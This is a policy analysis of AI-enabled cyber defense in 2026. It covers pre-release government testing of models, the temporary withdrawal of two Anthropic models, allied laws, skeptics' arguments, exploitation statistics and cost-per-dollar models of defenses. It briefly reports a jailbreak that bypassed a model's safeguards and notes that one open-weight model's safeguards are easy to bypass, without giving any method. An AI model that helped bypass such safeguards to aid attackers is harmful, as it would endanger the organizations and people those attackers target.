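- AI developers may voluntarily give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, so that agencies can test the models' cyber skills in secret.
- Agencies must speed up the defense of federal networks. CISA's three-day patching deadlines came out of this part.
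- The Treasury Department leads a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the repair of software flaws.
- DHS had until July 2 to plan how hospitals, banks and utilities would get the latest models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

The 30-day review gives the government advance notice of what a model can do. It adds to defenders' head start only if someone also uses the model during those days to find flaws in the country's software and gets them fixed, which is separate work from testing the model.

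### Did withdrawing Anthropic's models help defenders?

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It acted after someone reported a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. In practice, everyone lost access, including Americans. Commerce lifted the restriction on June 30, and the models became available again the next day.

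The case for the withdrawal is that defenders lose their head start if attackers can use the same model. Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days. If the jailbreak unlocked its full cyber capabilities, any criminal with an account could have used them, and switching off a closed model stops that immediately. The 19-day pause was also short compared with the months defenders had already spent working with Mythos Preview.

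The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues instead that the order locked out American and allied defenders while attackers kept their open models. After the ban ended, Anthropic described testing the jailbreak on less capable commercial models, and Aspen Digital interprets this as an indirect challenge to the reason for the ban.

The 13 Glasswing firms in Mosk's study disclosed about 470 more flaws a month than expected. At that rate, 19 days without the model or any substitute would have meant roughly 300 fewer disclosures. The true loss was probably smaller, because the firms could use older models in the meantime. A more lasting effect is that organizations now have to plan for losing their best model without warning, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

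Withdrawing Fable 5 may have helped, since anyone could buy it and only its safeguards kept criminals from using its cyber skills. Withdrawing Mythos 5 hindered defense and did little for safety, because it went only to vetted partners, who already had the unrestricted version for cyber work and gained little from a jailbreak. An order limited to Fable 5 would have kept most of the safety benefit, although some partners were foreign and the government may have worried about them too.

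The episode also put pressure on other developers to cooperate with the voluntary review, since they had seen what happened to Anthropic. In late June, OpenAI reportedly agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6 until CAISI had finished testing it.

### Sharing flaws without legal protection

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, followed on July 14. It brings AI developers together with providers of essential services to share information about flaws that AI finds and coordinate the response, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). It reportedly runs on an existing disclosure platform from Carnegie Mellon University. Aspen Digital couldn't find out how Gold Eagle would check patches, decide which industries to help first, or support organizations that can't fix the flaws it tells them about.

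Companies also need to feel safe sharing information. In July, CISA set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework of advisory councils to improve coordination with infrastructure operators (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Its charter leaves out the liability protection that companies had valued most in its predecessor, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A hospital that tells a council about a break-in could therefore face trouble with regulators.

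In November, the AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information was then close to expiring, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

### What allied governments do differently

Britain's AISI, like CAISI, depends on developers' cooperation to test closed models before release. The European Commission has more formal power. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. But this access doesn't give ENISA or national response teams a model for defending networks, so they still depend on what developers choose to offer.

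AISI has also used frontier models to confirm misconfigurations in its own cloud systems at relatively low cost, and has published a case study, according to Aspen Digital. A small public body could repeat this more easily than it could search the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities.

Several US allies put legal duties on the organizations that attackers target. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extends security rules to data centers and to companies that run other organizations' IT, and requires a first report of a serious incident within 24 hours. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 requires all but the smallest businesses to report ransom payments within 72 hours, and lets the government set minimum security standards for smart devices. These duties apply whether or not an attacker used AI, so they don't need rewriting for each new AI model. The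 United States passed an incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure in 2022, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

Japan has gone further in acting directly against attackers. Its active cyber defense law, passed in May 2025, lets the government analyze data about internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders. It also lets the police and the military break into servers used for an attack and disable them, normally with approval from an independent body. Disabling a server can protect a hospital that hasn't installed a patch, which few other measures can do. The protection may not last long, because the attacker can rent another server.

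Joint warnings are the easiest policy instrument for governments to use. On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged company boards to prepare within months. They wrote that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively" and that defenders had to do the same. The timing was awkward because a US government order was preventing defenders from using Anthropic's two best models that day.

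### Proposals to get AI to utilities, hospitals and towns

*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls on Congress to fund repairs at local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. CSIS also wants the companies in Project Glasswing to help write a security baseline for software the government buys. The baseline would bind federal contractors after six months.

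*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an IAPS memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, proposes that the government negotiate with AI developers for access to their models on behalf of agencies and infrastructure operators. The agreements would include cheaper models, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller ones. The memo also calls for agencies to search the government's in-house software for vulnerabilities, since no commercial vendor will fix it. Hospitals and utilities often can't stop a machine to patch it, so the memo proposes AI tools that recommend other protections. An earlier IAPS memo, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, asked for grants, training and free services for infrastructure operators.

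Aspen Digital is more concerned about defenders who get a model but can't judge its output. It wants CISA to publish a catalog of useful models and tools, with worked examples and training, and to create an ANCHOR-CI council to distribute them. University clinics and state volunteer corps could then help locally.

| Proposal | Supporters | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government review of models before release | CSIS | Adopted, but voluntary; CSIS wants it compulsory for the largest models |
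| Clearinghouse for flaws | CSIS, Aspen Digital | Adopted as Gold Eagle |
| Negotiated access for agencies and operators | IAPS | Partly adopted; a presidential memorandum tells agencies to speed up access, but no agreement for utilities or hospitals appears to be public |
| Grants and training for small operators | CSIS, IAPS | No new federal program apparent; CISA's budget request would cut training |
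| Security baseline for federal software | CSIS | Not adopted; the White House withdrew an older rule for suppliers in January |
| Catalog of AI tools and a council to distribute them | Aspen Digital | The June order tells CISA to help operators get tools, but neither the catalog nor the council appears to exist |

The government has mostly adopted the proposals that cost little, and it had already ordered the first two when CSIS endorsed them. AI companies have instead provided much of the practical help for small operators, such as the pilot for state and local governments that the Center for Internet Security (2026) runs with OpenAI. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make more use of defensive AI (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Congress would have to fund grants on the scale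 that CSIS wants. Democrats won both chambers in November, and their first plans include aggressive oversight of CISA's budget cuts, according to Starks (2026) in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*.

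## The argument that deliberate tilting cannot change the balance

More money from Congress would achieve little if no deliberate effort could shift the balance between attackers and defenders. The case for that view combines four claims, which come from different people:

- Equivalent AI spreads within months. The consulting firm Booz Allen tests whether models can take over a simulated Windows network by themselves. In its first results, only Mythos did so reliably. GPT-6 Astra matched it less than a week later, and Booz Allen expects every model to pass within six months, according to Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*.
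- Patches reach the weakest organizations too late. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, make this case in the most detail.
- Most intruders don't need new flaws. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, argues that stolen passwords, phishing and old, unpatched flaws still cause most break-ins.
- Market forces will decide which defenses spread, whatever governments do. Nobody prominent appears to defend this claim in its pure form. Elze comes closest, because he expects the industry to adapt once attacks become cheap enough, as it has before.

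None of these writers thinks defenders should give up. But if all four claims were fully true, policy could do very little.

### What is left when a head start ends

There is good evidence that AI capability spreads quickly. Open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, and one, GLM-5.2, sometimes completed Booz Allen's simulated attack. Sanabria points out that Booz Allen left out the cost of the runs and probably had nobody defending the network. Bruce Schneier expects AI companies' monitoring for misuse to become "increasingly irrelevant" as more people run powerful models on their own machines (Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*).

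But a flaw fixed during a head start stays fixed after the head start ends. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 flaws in a popular program, and attackers get an equivalent model five months later. If the maintainers fix 600 of the flaws in that time and users install the patches, attackers will find only the other 400. A better model will later find flaws that this one missed, so defenders will need another head start, but they won't have to fix the first 600 again.

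If the maintainers find all 1,000 flaws but fix only 60, the head start achieves almost nothing. The Linux kernel was in a similar position in early November, when it had fixes for 6 percent of the flaws OpenAI had found. The spread of AI therefore limits how long defenders have, and their gain depends on how many repairs reach users in that time.

### Has exploitation surged since Mythos Preview?

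If AI had already given attackers a large advantage, they should be exploiting more flaws, exploiting them sooner, or both. Two security companies publish figures on this. VulnCheck counts flaws of any age when it first sees evidence that they have been used in an attack. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives VulnCheck's figures for earlier years. Rapid7 (2026) counts only newly disclosed flaws with high severity scores, and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its latest quarter.

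| Measure | Before 2026 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws newly known to be exploited (VulnCheck) | 884 in 2025 | 495 in the first half |
| Share of those exploited by the day the CVE appeared | 24% in 2024, 29% in 2025 | 23% in the first half |
| Median time from CVE to first known exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half |
| New high-severity flaws exploited (Rapid7) | 71 in 2024, 146 in 2025 | 43 in the third quarter |
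| Average time from disclosure to exploitation (Rapid7) | | 3 days in the third quarter |

The second row gives a rough count of zero-days. It shows an average of about 128 flaws per half-year in 2025 and 116 in the first half of 2026, so zero-day use seems to have fallen slightly. Some of these flaws were not true zero-days, because the vendor had published a warning before the CVE appeared, as Patrick Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*. Charrier and colleagues, using a stricter definition, found between 60 and 100 zero-days every year from 2021 to 2025.

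A quiet first half of 2026 is weak evidence, because few attackers can have had a model as good as Mythos Preview by June. The third quarter is a better test. Rapid7 counted 43 flaws that quarter, about 18 percent more than its quarterly average for 2025, if it used the same method for both. Christiaan Beek, who runs its intelligence team, said a surge in exploitation "hasn't materialized". Sanabria hadn't seen a rise in zero-day use by mid-September either. He suspects that attackers are doing well enough with years-old flaws.

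However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded at the end of September that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Britain's NCSC has since reported a marked rise in attacks that use AI. The evidence rules out an explosion of new attacks before October, but is much less informative about the months after it.

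Attackers have clearly become faster. VulnCheck's median fell by a third, and 71 percent of the exploitation that Rapid7 tracked began within a week of disclosure. But this trend began before Mythos Preview. The incident-response company Mandiant estimated in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) that the average time to exploit in 2025 was minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out. A few zero-days that attackers used in secret for months can pull such an average below zero.

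Publishing AI-found flaws could also have helped attackers. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs published each month doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. So far, attackers have mostly ignored these flaws. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only 14 of 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

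### Murphy and Stone on organizations that fall behind

Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone wrote their paper in 2025 as fellows at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They worry mainly about "trailing-edge organizations", which spend little on security, depend on old software and install patches slowly. Such organizations are common. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication.

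An earlier result by Garfinkel and Dafoe is more encouraging for defenders. If both sides keep spending more, attackers benefit at first, but defenders benefit once they spend enough to find nearly every flaw. Murphy and Stone object that this doesn't help an organization that isn't spending.

They present their argument in words, but it amounts to a simple condition. An attack is worthwhile when

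q × g > c + r

Here q is the chance that the attack succeeds, g is what the attacker gains if it succeeds, c is the cost of the attack, and r is the expected loss from getting caught. Many poorly defended organizations have been safe only because skilled attackers are scarce and their time is expensive, which keeps c high.

Murphy and Stone expect AI to change three of the four terms. It lowers c by doing the attacker's work, and it lets people without technical training attack. It lowers r by removing clues that investigators rely on, such as reused malware and the hours an attacker works. It raises q because attackers can have a working exploit before a slow organization installs the patch.

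For example, suppose a small company is worth $20,000 to a criminal and an attack has a 5 percent chance of success. The expected gain is $1,000. Ignoring the risk of arrest, an attack that takes $2,000 of a person's time isn't worth trying, but one that an AI model can run for $200 is. The company would have to cut the attacker's chance of success below 1 percent to become unattractive again. (The numbers are invented.)

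The argument rests on three main assumptions:

1. Criminals can get a capable model that will help them. This is now true, since GLM-5.3's weights are public and its safeguards are easy to bypass.
2. A shortage of skilled labor, rather than of vulnerable targets, limits the number of attacks. The steady number of flaws exploited soon after publication fits this. But if labor were the only limit, cheap AI should have produced a surge by the autumn. Criminals may just be slow to change their methods. Only 8 percent of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described AI as part of an operation, and people still chose the targets.
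3. Weak organizations improve only after an attack, and then slowly.

The 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax illustrates the last assumption. In March, the company learned of a critical flaw in the web software Apache Struts. Its staff finished patching within days but missed one old application, which attackers used in May to get in and steal records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to install automatic patching tools and keep a complete inventory of its systems, and it had done neither.

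### Which measures would change their conclusion?

Murphy and Stone accept that weak organizations benefit when their suppliers fix software. They also note that cloud products get patches much sooner, because the supplier installs them. This is the best reply to the claim that patches arrive too late. An update that installs itself protects a school that has no security staff and has never heard of the flaw, and it lowers q for every customer at once.

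The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how much this could achieve. It infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier that protected every computer on which it was installed.

Automatic updates don't reach everything, though. In 2014, the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a simple fix for a serious flaw called Heartbleed. Makers of firewalls and industrial controls then needed weeks to build it into their own products, and some makers no longer existed. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act should reduce this problem for new products, but it won't help owners of old ones. It also wouldn't have protected Equifax, which had built the vulnerable application itself and lost track of it. An AI tool that inventories a company's systems might have found the application.

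Murphy and Stone's own remedies are all forms of deliberate tilting. They want people to be able to sue a company that loses their data if it failed to meet a minimum security standard set by law. They also propose subsidized security audits for small firms and public investment in defenses that weak organizations can use at little cost. They are therefore arguing for helping these organizations before they are attacked.

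### How attackers actually get in

Elze is right that most break-ins don't start with an exploit. But exploits are the largest single cause in the two best-known collections of cases, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026):

| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% |
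| Phishing and similar deception | 22% | 17% |
| Access bought or taken over from another intruder | | 10% |

Verizon's figures cover how breaches up to late 2025 began, excluding accidents and misuse by insiders. Mandiant's cover the 2025 investigations in which it could identify how the attacker got in, and its clients are organizations that sought outside help. The deception row combines phishing (16 percent) with pretexting (6 percent) for Verizon, and voice phishing (11 percent) with email phishing (6 percent) for Mandiant. In pretexting, an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust.

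Both collections predate Mythos Preview, so neither measures the effect of the newest models. Verizon's figure for credentials also fell from 22 percent the year before partly because Verizon began counting pretexting separately, according to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

Passwords look more important if one counts their use at any stage of an attack rather than only the first. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39 percent of the breaches Verizon studied, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* found that weaknesses in how organizations manage logins and permissions played a material role in almost 90 percent of the company's investigations. That is a much looser test, and the company sells products that address such weaknesses.

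By these figures, removing every flaw that attackers could exploit to get in would prevent at most 31 percent of the breaches Verizon studied, or about 16 percent if attackers got in another way in half of those cases. Part of that reduction would come from patching old flaws, which depends more on installing patches than on finding bugs.

Fixing flaws also helps after an intruder has logged in with a stolen password. For example, patching a server against the Linux flaws that OpenAI found makes the password to an ordinary account on it less useful to an intruder.

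Secure default settings deal with passwords directly and deserve more attention in a debate dominated by flaws that AI finds. Organizations took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions that Verizon observed in third-party cloud accounts. AI also mostly helps attackers with familiar methods. Fewer than 2.5 percent of Verizon's observations of AI-assisted malware involved uncommon techniques.

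### Would the market do it anyway?

Past cases support Elze's claim that the industry adapts. Thieves stole card data from the payment systems of large American retailers for years, but this became less profitable when chip cards made fraud harder and encryption made the stolen data less useful. Computers used to ship with many services open to the network, until firewalls enabled by default blocked access to them. Browser makers eventually removed plugins such as Flash because the plugins were impossible to defend at scale.

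But companies that controlled a shared system had to choose to make each of these changes, often after years of damage. The same is true of Apple's memory protection. CHERI, which no single company can adopt alone, has spread much more slowly. So market forces can work, but they are slow where responsibility is divided, and government purchasing or a legal duty could speed up adoption.

The market also fails when the harm falls on other people. The WannaCry attackers received about $250,000 in ransom, while their victims lost at least 16,000 times as much. Patients suffered when the attack disrupted British hospitals, and drivers across the American South faced panic buying of gasoline after the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021. A company that considers only its own expected losses will spend too little to prevent such harm.

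The skeptics have a stronger case against voluntary policy. A company that sees no commercial reason to publish a memory-safety roadmap can ignore CISA's request for one. The Cyber Resilience Act would be harder to ignore, but its main duties are not yet in force.

### Schneier's hopeful long-run account

Schneier imagines a future in which AI writes much of the world's software on demand, sometimes for a single use, and checks it for flaws before anyone runs it. New code would then contain few easily found flaws. Custom programs would also be harder to attack, because an outsider usually couldn't get a copy to study.

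In his most optimistic version, AI agents continuously search the software on a network for flaws and patch them. Defenders share their discoveries, so each flaw has to be found only once. For old programs that nobody can patch, other AI systems inspect incoming data and block attacks before they reach the program. Customers would need the right to change software they have bought, because vendors now control when patches come out.

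Schneier on Security lists five unknowns on which this future depends:

- how well AI can find flaws in commercial software without its source code;
- whether AI will learn to write secure code;
- how quickly AI can produce reliable patches and customers can install them;
- how common and how hard to find the remaining flaws are, and how well attackers coordinate;
- whether attackers can manipulate the defensive AI systems themselves.

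The first has largely turned out as Schneier expected, since several companies' models can now search compiled programs, which helps attackers as well as vendors. Patching remains the weakest part of his account, because maintainers have fixed only 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported.

Even if everything goes well, Schneier expects attackers to move "up the stack" to deceiving people, stealing passwords and abusing things that a system permits by design. Those methods would then make up a larger share of the remaining attacks, which would make Elze's point more important.

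Murphy and Stone also expect AI to favor defenders eventually, in writing new code and in spotting intruders on a network. They disagree with the optimists mainly about the years before then, when most of the code in use will still be old.

### Which strategies survive the skeptical case

The skeptics are right that restricting access or filtering training data can't keep attackers weak for long. Both can delay attackers by months, but the delay helps only if defenders use it to get repairs installed. Credits for finding more flaws do little good when maintainers can't fix the ones they already have. Advice and voluntary pledges also won't reach many of the organizations that ignore security until someone attacks them.

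The argument is much weaker against automatic updates, memory-safe code, protective hardware and secure default settings. These still work when attackers have equally good AI, and most of them protect people who do nothing. The argument is also weaker against removing unsupported devices, but the owner has to act, so removal requires an enforceable order or money for a replacement.

These measures take years to spread because equipment and old code stay in use for so long. Early access is most useful as a stopgap during those years, provided it goes first to suppliers whose fixes reach everyone else automatically.

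## What each strategy buys for its cost

Early access, paid repairs and new hardware compete for the same money, but nobody knows which prevents the most damage per dollar. Most of the evidence consists of counts of flaws rather than estimates of losses. Mosk could measure how many flaws the Glasswing firms disclosed, but not whether their customers installed the patches. CSIS observes that the strongest results from AI-enabled defense still come from pilots and controlled settings.

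The burden also falls on different people. An AI company supplies credits, a volunteer gives up evenings to check the resulting reports, and a hospital loses the use of a machine while someone patches it. A program can seem to require little from the company that announces it because other people do most of the work.

Flaws also vary widely in importance. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) cites research finding that attackers exploit only about 5 percent of them. Losses are uneven as well. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) puts the median yearly loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, and the average for the worst tenth of incidents at more than $28 million. But the insurer Coalition's average claim in 2025 was only $116,000, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data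 theft* (2026). The two sources probably cover different victims, since big breaches are more likely to become public.

### Expected loss avoided per dollar

A common measure has to count losses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the harm from AI-assisted attacks by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from each success, then comparing the result with and without AI. The same calculation can value a defense:

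loss avoided per dollar = (N₀ × P₀ × h₀ − N₁ × P₁ × h₁) / C

N is the number of attacks, P the chance of success and h the damage from a successful attack. The subscript 0 means without the defense and 1 means with it. C is the cost to everyone involved, including unpaid maintainers.

Suppose an industry faces 1,000 attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The yearly loss is $5 million. If automatic updates cut the success rate to 3 percent and cost $500,000 a year, they avoid $2 million in losses, or $4 for every dollar spent. (These numbers are invented.)

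Cost per flaw found is much easier to calculate, but it is misleading. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) highlights a figure of roughly $1,280 for OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel. When OpenAI published the results, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws, so the cost per fixed flaw was about $20,000. If attackers would have used one in 200 of those flaws, the cost per fix that mattered was about $4 million. That figure will fall as Linux developers fix more of the flaws, but it will still be about $256,000 if they fix them all.

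A search that costs $10,000 per flaw could therefore be better value. For example, if it covers VPN gateways and attackers would have used one in ten of the flaws it finds, each flaw they would have used costs $100,000 to find.

### Which security measures go with smaller losses?

Insurers have some of the best data, because a claim means that somebody lost money. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews 18 studies of real organizations, 11 of them from industry. The best predictor of security incidents was an organization's attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach, followed by how quickly it patched. In one study of the insurer Coalition's customers, those running software that no longer got updates were 3.69 times as likely to file a claim, the largest ratio in that study.

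Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compares insurance records with questionnaires in which companies described their defenses. For each measure, it divides the rate of claims and reported incidents among firms without the measure by the rate among firms with it. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how many incidents would be prevented if every firm adopted the measure, assuming the measure caused the whole difference between the two rates.

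| Measure | Incident rate without it, divided by rate with it | Firms that had it | Incidents avoided if all firms had it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that enforces secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Control of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% | 21% |

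Enforcing secure settings has by far the highest ratio of benefit to cost, but almost every firm already does it, so promoting it further would add little. Fast patching has a lower ratio, but far more firms could still adopt it.

The estimates are surely too high, and they can't be added together, because firms that do one of these things tend to do the others. In the last two rows, for example, patching critical flaws quickly has a lower ratio than patching less severe ones quickly, though it should matter more. A firm that aims to fix even the less severe flaws within a week is probably well run in other ways.

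The evidence on multi-factor authentication is similarly puzzling. A Microsoft study in the review found that it cut the risk to individual accounts by 99 percent, but firms that didn't use it everywhere had only 1.44 times the incident rate of firms that did. Some firms may have applied it inconsistently, and it doesn't stop attackers who get in another way.

More recent studies found smaller effects. In 2025, Marsh McLennan found that each 25 percent increase in the share of computers with software that detects and responds to intrusions went with a 10 percent lower chance of a breach. Login methods that resist phishing went with a 9 percent lower chance than those that don't. Recamara reports in *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* that firms that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13 percent less likely to have a serious incident. A rehearsal can't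 prevent a break-in by itself, so this difference too may partly reflect better management.

Another method is to examine past attacks and ask what would have stopped them. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), a study of a British government scheme for basic security, estimated that patch management would have been effective in 19 of 45 incidents, or 42 percent. An earlier study put the share at 87.5 percent. Such results depend heavily on which incidents researchers choose.

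The insurers' data link exposed remote-access equipment to more incidents. Coalition's customers with a VPN login page open to the internet were three to four times as likely to have an incident. Another insurer, At-Bay, traced 73 percent of ransomware intrusions with a known entry point to VPNs, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*. An earlier At-Bay study, reported by Business Wire, found that users of certain Cisco and Citrix VPNs were nearly seven times as likely to suffer ransomware as firms with no detectable VPN. These comparisons support removing such equipment more than buying a newer version.

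### Models of AI cyber risk

Insurance data describe the past, so they can't show what a defense will be worth against better AI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change these numbers for one of the nine, and language models simulating experts did so for the rest.

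AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine models, and no single factor explained most of the increase. A defense that only lowers the chance of success would therefore leave attackers free to make more attempts or choose richer victims.

Analysts could use the models to value a defense by estimating its effect on each factor, but the numbers aren't yet good enough. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results to make decisions.

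Cost-benefit studies of particular AI-era defenses are even rarer. The Great Refactor has one, but its result depends on how many flaws old libraries contain. According to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), there is no known published breakdown of patching costs.

### The strategies side by side

The table compares the cases. "Estimate" marks figures that come from a model, a forecast or someone's judgment. The evidence ratings and attackers' likely responses are also judgments.

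| Strategy | Stage it acts on | Who pays, and known cost | Best measured effect | Time to effect | Likely attacker response | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access (Project Glasswing) | Finding flaws | Anthropic: up to $100 million in credits; partners: staff time | 40 to 120% more disclosures (estimate) | Weeks | Get an equivalent model | Moderate; one study with imperfect comparison groups |
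| Trusted access and tools (OpenAI) | Finding and fixing flaws | OpenAI: $1 billion in promised credits | Reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed | Months | Steal or fake an account | Weak; the company's own counts |
| AI repair of open-source code | Finding and fixing flaws | AI companies: $1.21 million for the Linux run; maintainers: unpaid time | Maintainers patched 12% of Anthropic's reports | Weeks to years | Study patches and attack slow users | Good on fixes, none on losses |
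| Rust for new code (Android) | Preventing flaws | Google: no published figure | Roughly 80% fewer memory-safety flaws in five years, only partly due to Rust | Years | Use logic flaws or older code | Good on flaws, none on losses |
| AI translation of old code (Great Refactor) | Preventing flaws | Government and industry: $100 million (estimate) | None yet; savings of $270 million to $2 billion (estimate) | By 2030 | Use logic flaws | Weak; a forecast |
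| CHERI | Blocking the use of flaws | UK program: £187 million | Would stop 36% of 72 past flaws without compartments (estimate) | Ten years or more | Use logic flaws or settle for a crash | Moderate; laboratory tests and expert judgment |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Preventing flaws, fixing them and installing patches | Manufacturers: up to €29 billion (estimate) | None yet; savings of €180 to €290 billion a year (estimate) | From December 2027 | Attack older products | Weak; a forecast |
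| Retiring unsupported devices | Removing flaws that nobody will fix | Owners: no published total | Unsupported software goes with 3.69 times the chance of a claim | One to two years | Attack newer devices or steal passwords | Moderate; a correlation |
| Filtering open-weight models (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Delaying attackers | Moonshot: no published figure | Two to four weeks less progress in exploit skill (estimate) | On release | Switch models or retrain | Weak; one company's test |
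| US national strategy | All of them | Taxpayers: no separate budget for the main cyber measures | None | Unknown | Depends on the measure | Weak |

The table gives a measured effect on losses only for unsupported devices, and even that is a correlation. The large savings are all forecasts.

### How to spend $100 million

An example can show which unknowns matter most. Suppose a funder has $100 million and can spend it on more AI search, on triage and patching, or on replacing unsupported devices. The example uses the f × p × d model for the first two options and assumes that:

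- the software in question has 200,000 serious flaws, of which defenders have already found 20 percent (f);
- maintainers have patched 12 percent of the flaws found (p), as with Anthropic's reports, and will patch the same share of any new findings;
- users install half of the patches in time (d);
- each flaw that stays open causes an average loss of $24,000, because attackers use 0.5 percent of flaws and do $4.8 million of damage with each, as in the Great Refactor's estimate;
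- AI search costs $1,279 per flaw, as in the Linux run;
- triaging, repairing, testing and releasing a fix costs $5,000 per flaw, which is a guess;
- replacing a device costs $5,000, and its owner would otherwise have kept it for three more years;
- an owner of unsupported equipment has 3.69 times the usual chance of a claim, and half of the difference is due to the equipment;
- attackers who lose one way in don't find another.

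Spending everything on search would find about 78,000 more flaws and raise f from 20 to 59 percent. Maintainers would patch 12 percent of the new findings, and users would install half of those patches in time. This would remove about 4,700 flaws and avoid $113 million in losses.

Spending the money on triage and patching would fix 20,000 flaws that defenders have already found, raising p from 12 to 62 percent. Half of those patches would reach users in time, removing 10,000 flaws and avoiding $240 million in losses.

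The same money would replace 20,000 devices. Coalition's customers filed claims at a rate of 1.54 percent a year, for an expected loss of about $1,800 a year. At 3.69 times that rate, an owner's expected loss would be about $4,800 a year higher. Half of that increase over three years is $7,200 per device, or $144 million for all 20,000.

Patching wins under these assumptions. The ranking depends most on how many of the new findings maintainers fix and on how much damage an open flaw causes:

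| Assumption changed | AI search | Triage and patching | Replacing devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $113 million | $240 million | $144 million |
| Maintainers fix none of the new findings | $0 | $240 million | $144 million |
| Maintainers fix half of the new findings | $469 million | $240 million | $144 million |
| An open flaw causes a loss of $5,000 | $23 million | $50 million | $144 million |
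| An open flaw causes a loss of $60,000 | $281 million | $600 million | $144 million |

Search overtakes device replacement when maintainers fix more than 15 percent of the new findings, and it overtakes patching at 26 percent. A large company that searches its own code can easily exceed both rates, and so can some open-source projects. Linux now fixes nearly 2,000 CVEs per kernel release, after several years at about 500, according to TechSpot (2026).

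But search returns more than patching only if someone else does the repairs for free. At $5,000 each, the extra repairs in the third row would cost maintainers $195 million in time that the funder doesn't pay for. Counting that time, search returns $1.59 for each dollar, compared with $2.40 for patching. In the original scenario, search returns only 77 cents.

Spending on devices ranks ahead of patching when an unpatched flaw causes an average loss of less than about $14,400. The example uses an average loss of $24,000, based on damage of $4.8 million for each exploited flaw, or about 41 average Coalition claims. That much damage is plausible for a library used in thousands of products but far too high for a program with few users. If each exploited flaw led to only one average claim, $100 million spent on patching would avoid less than $6 million in losses.

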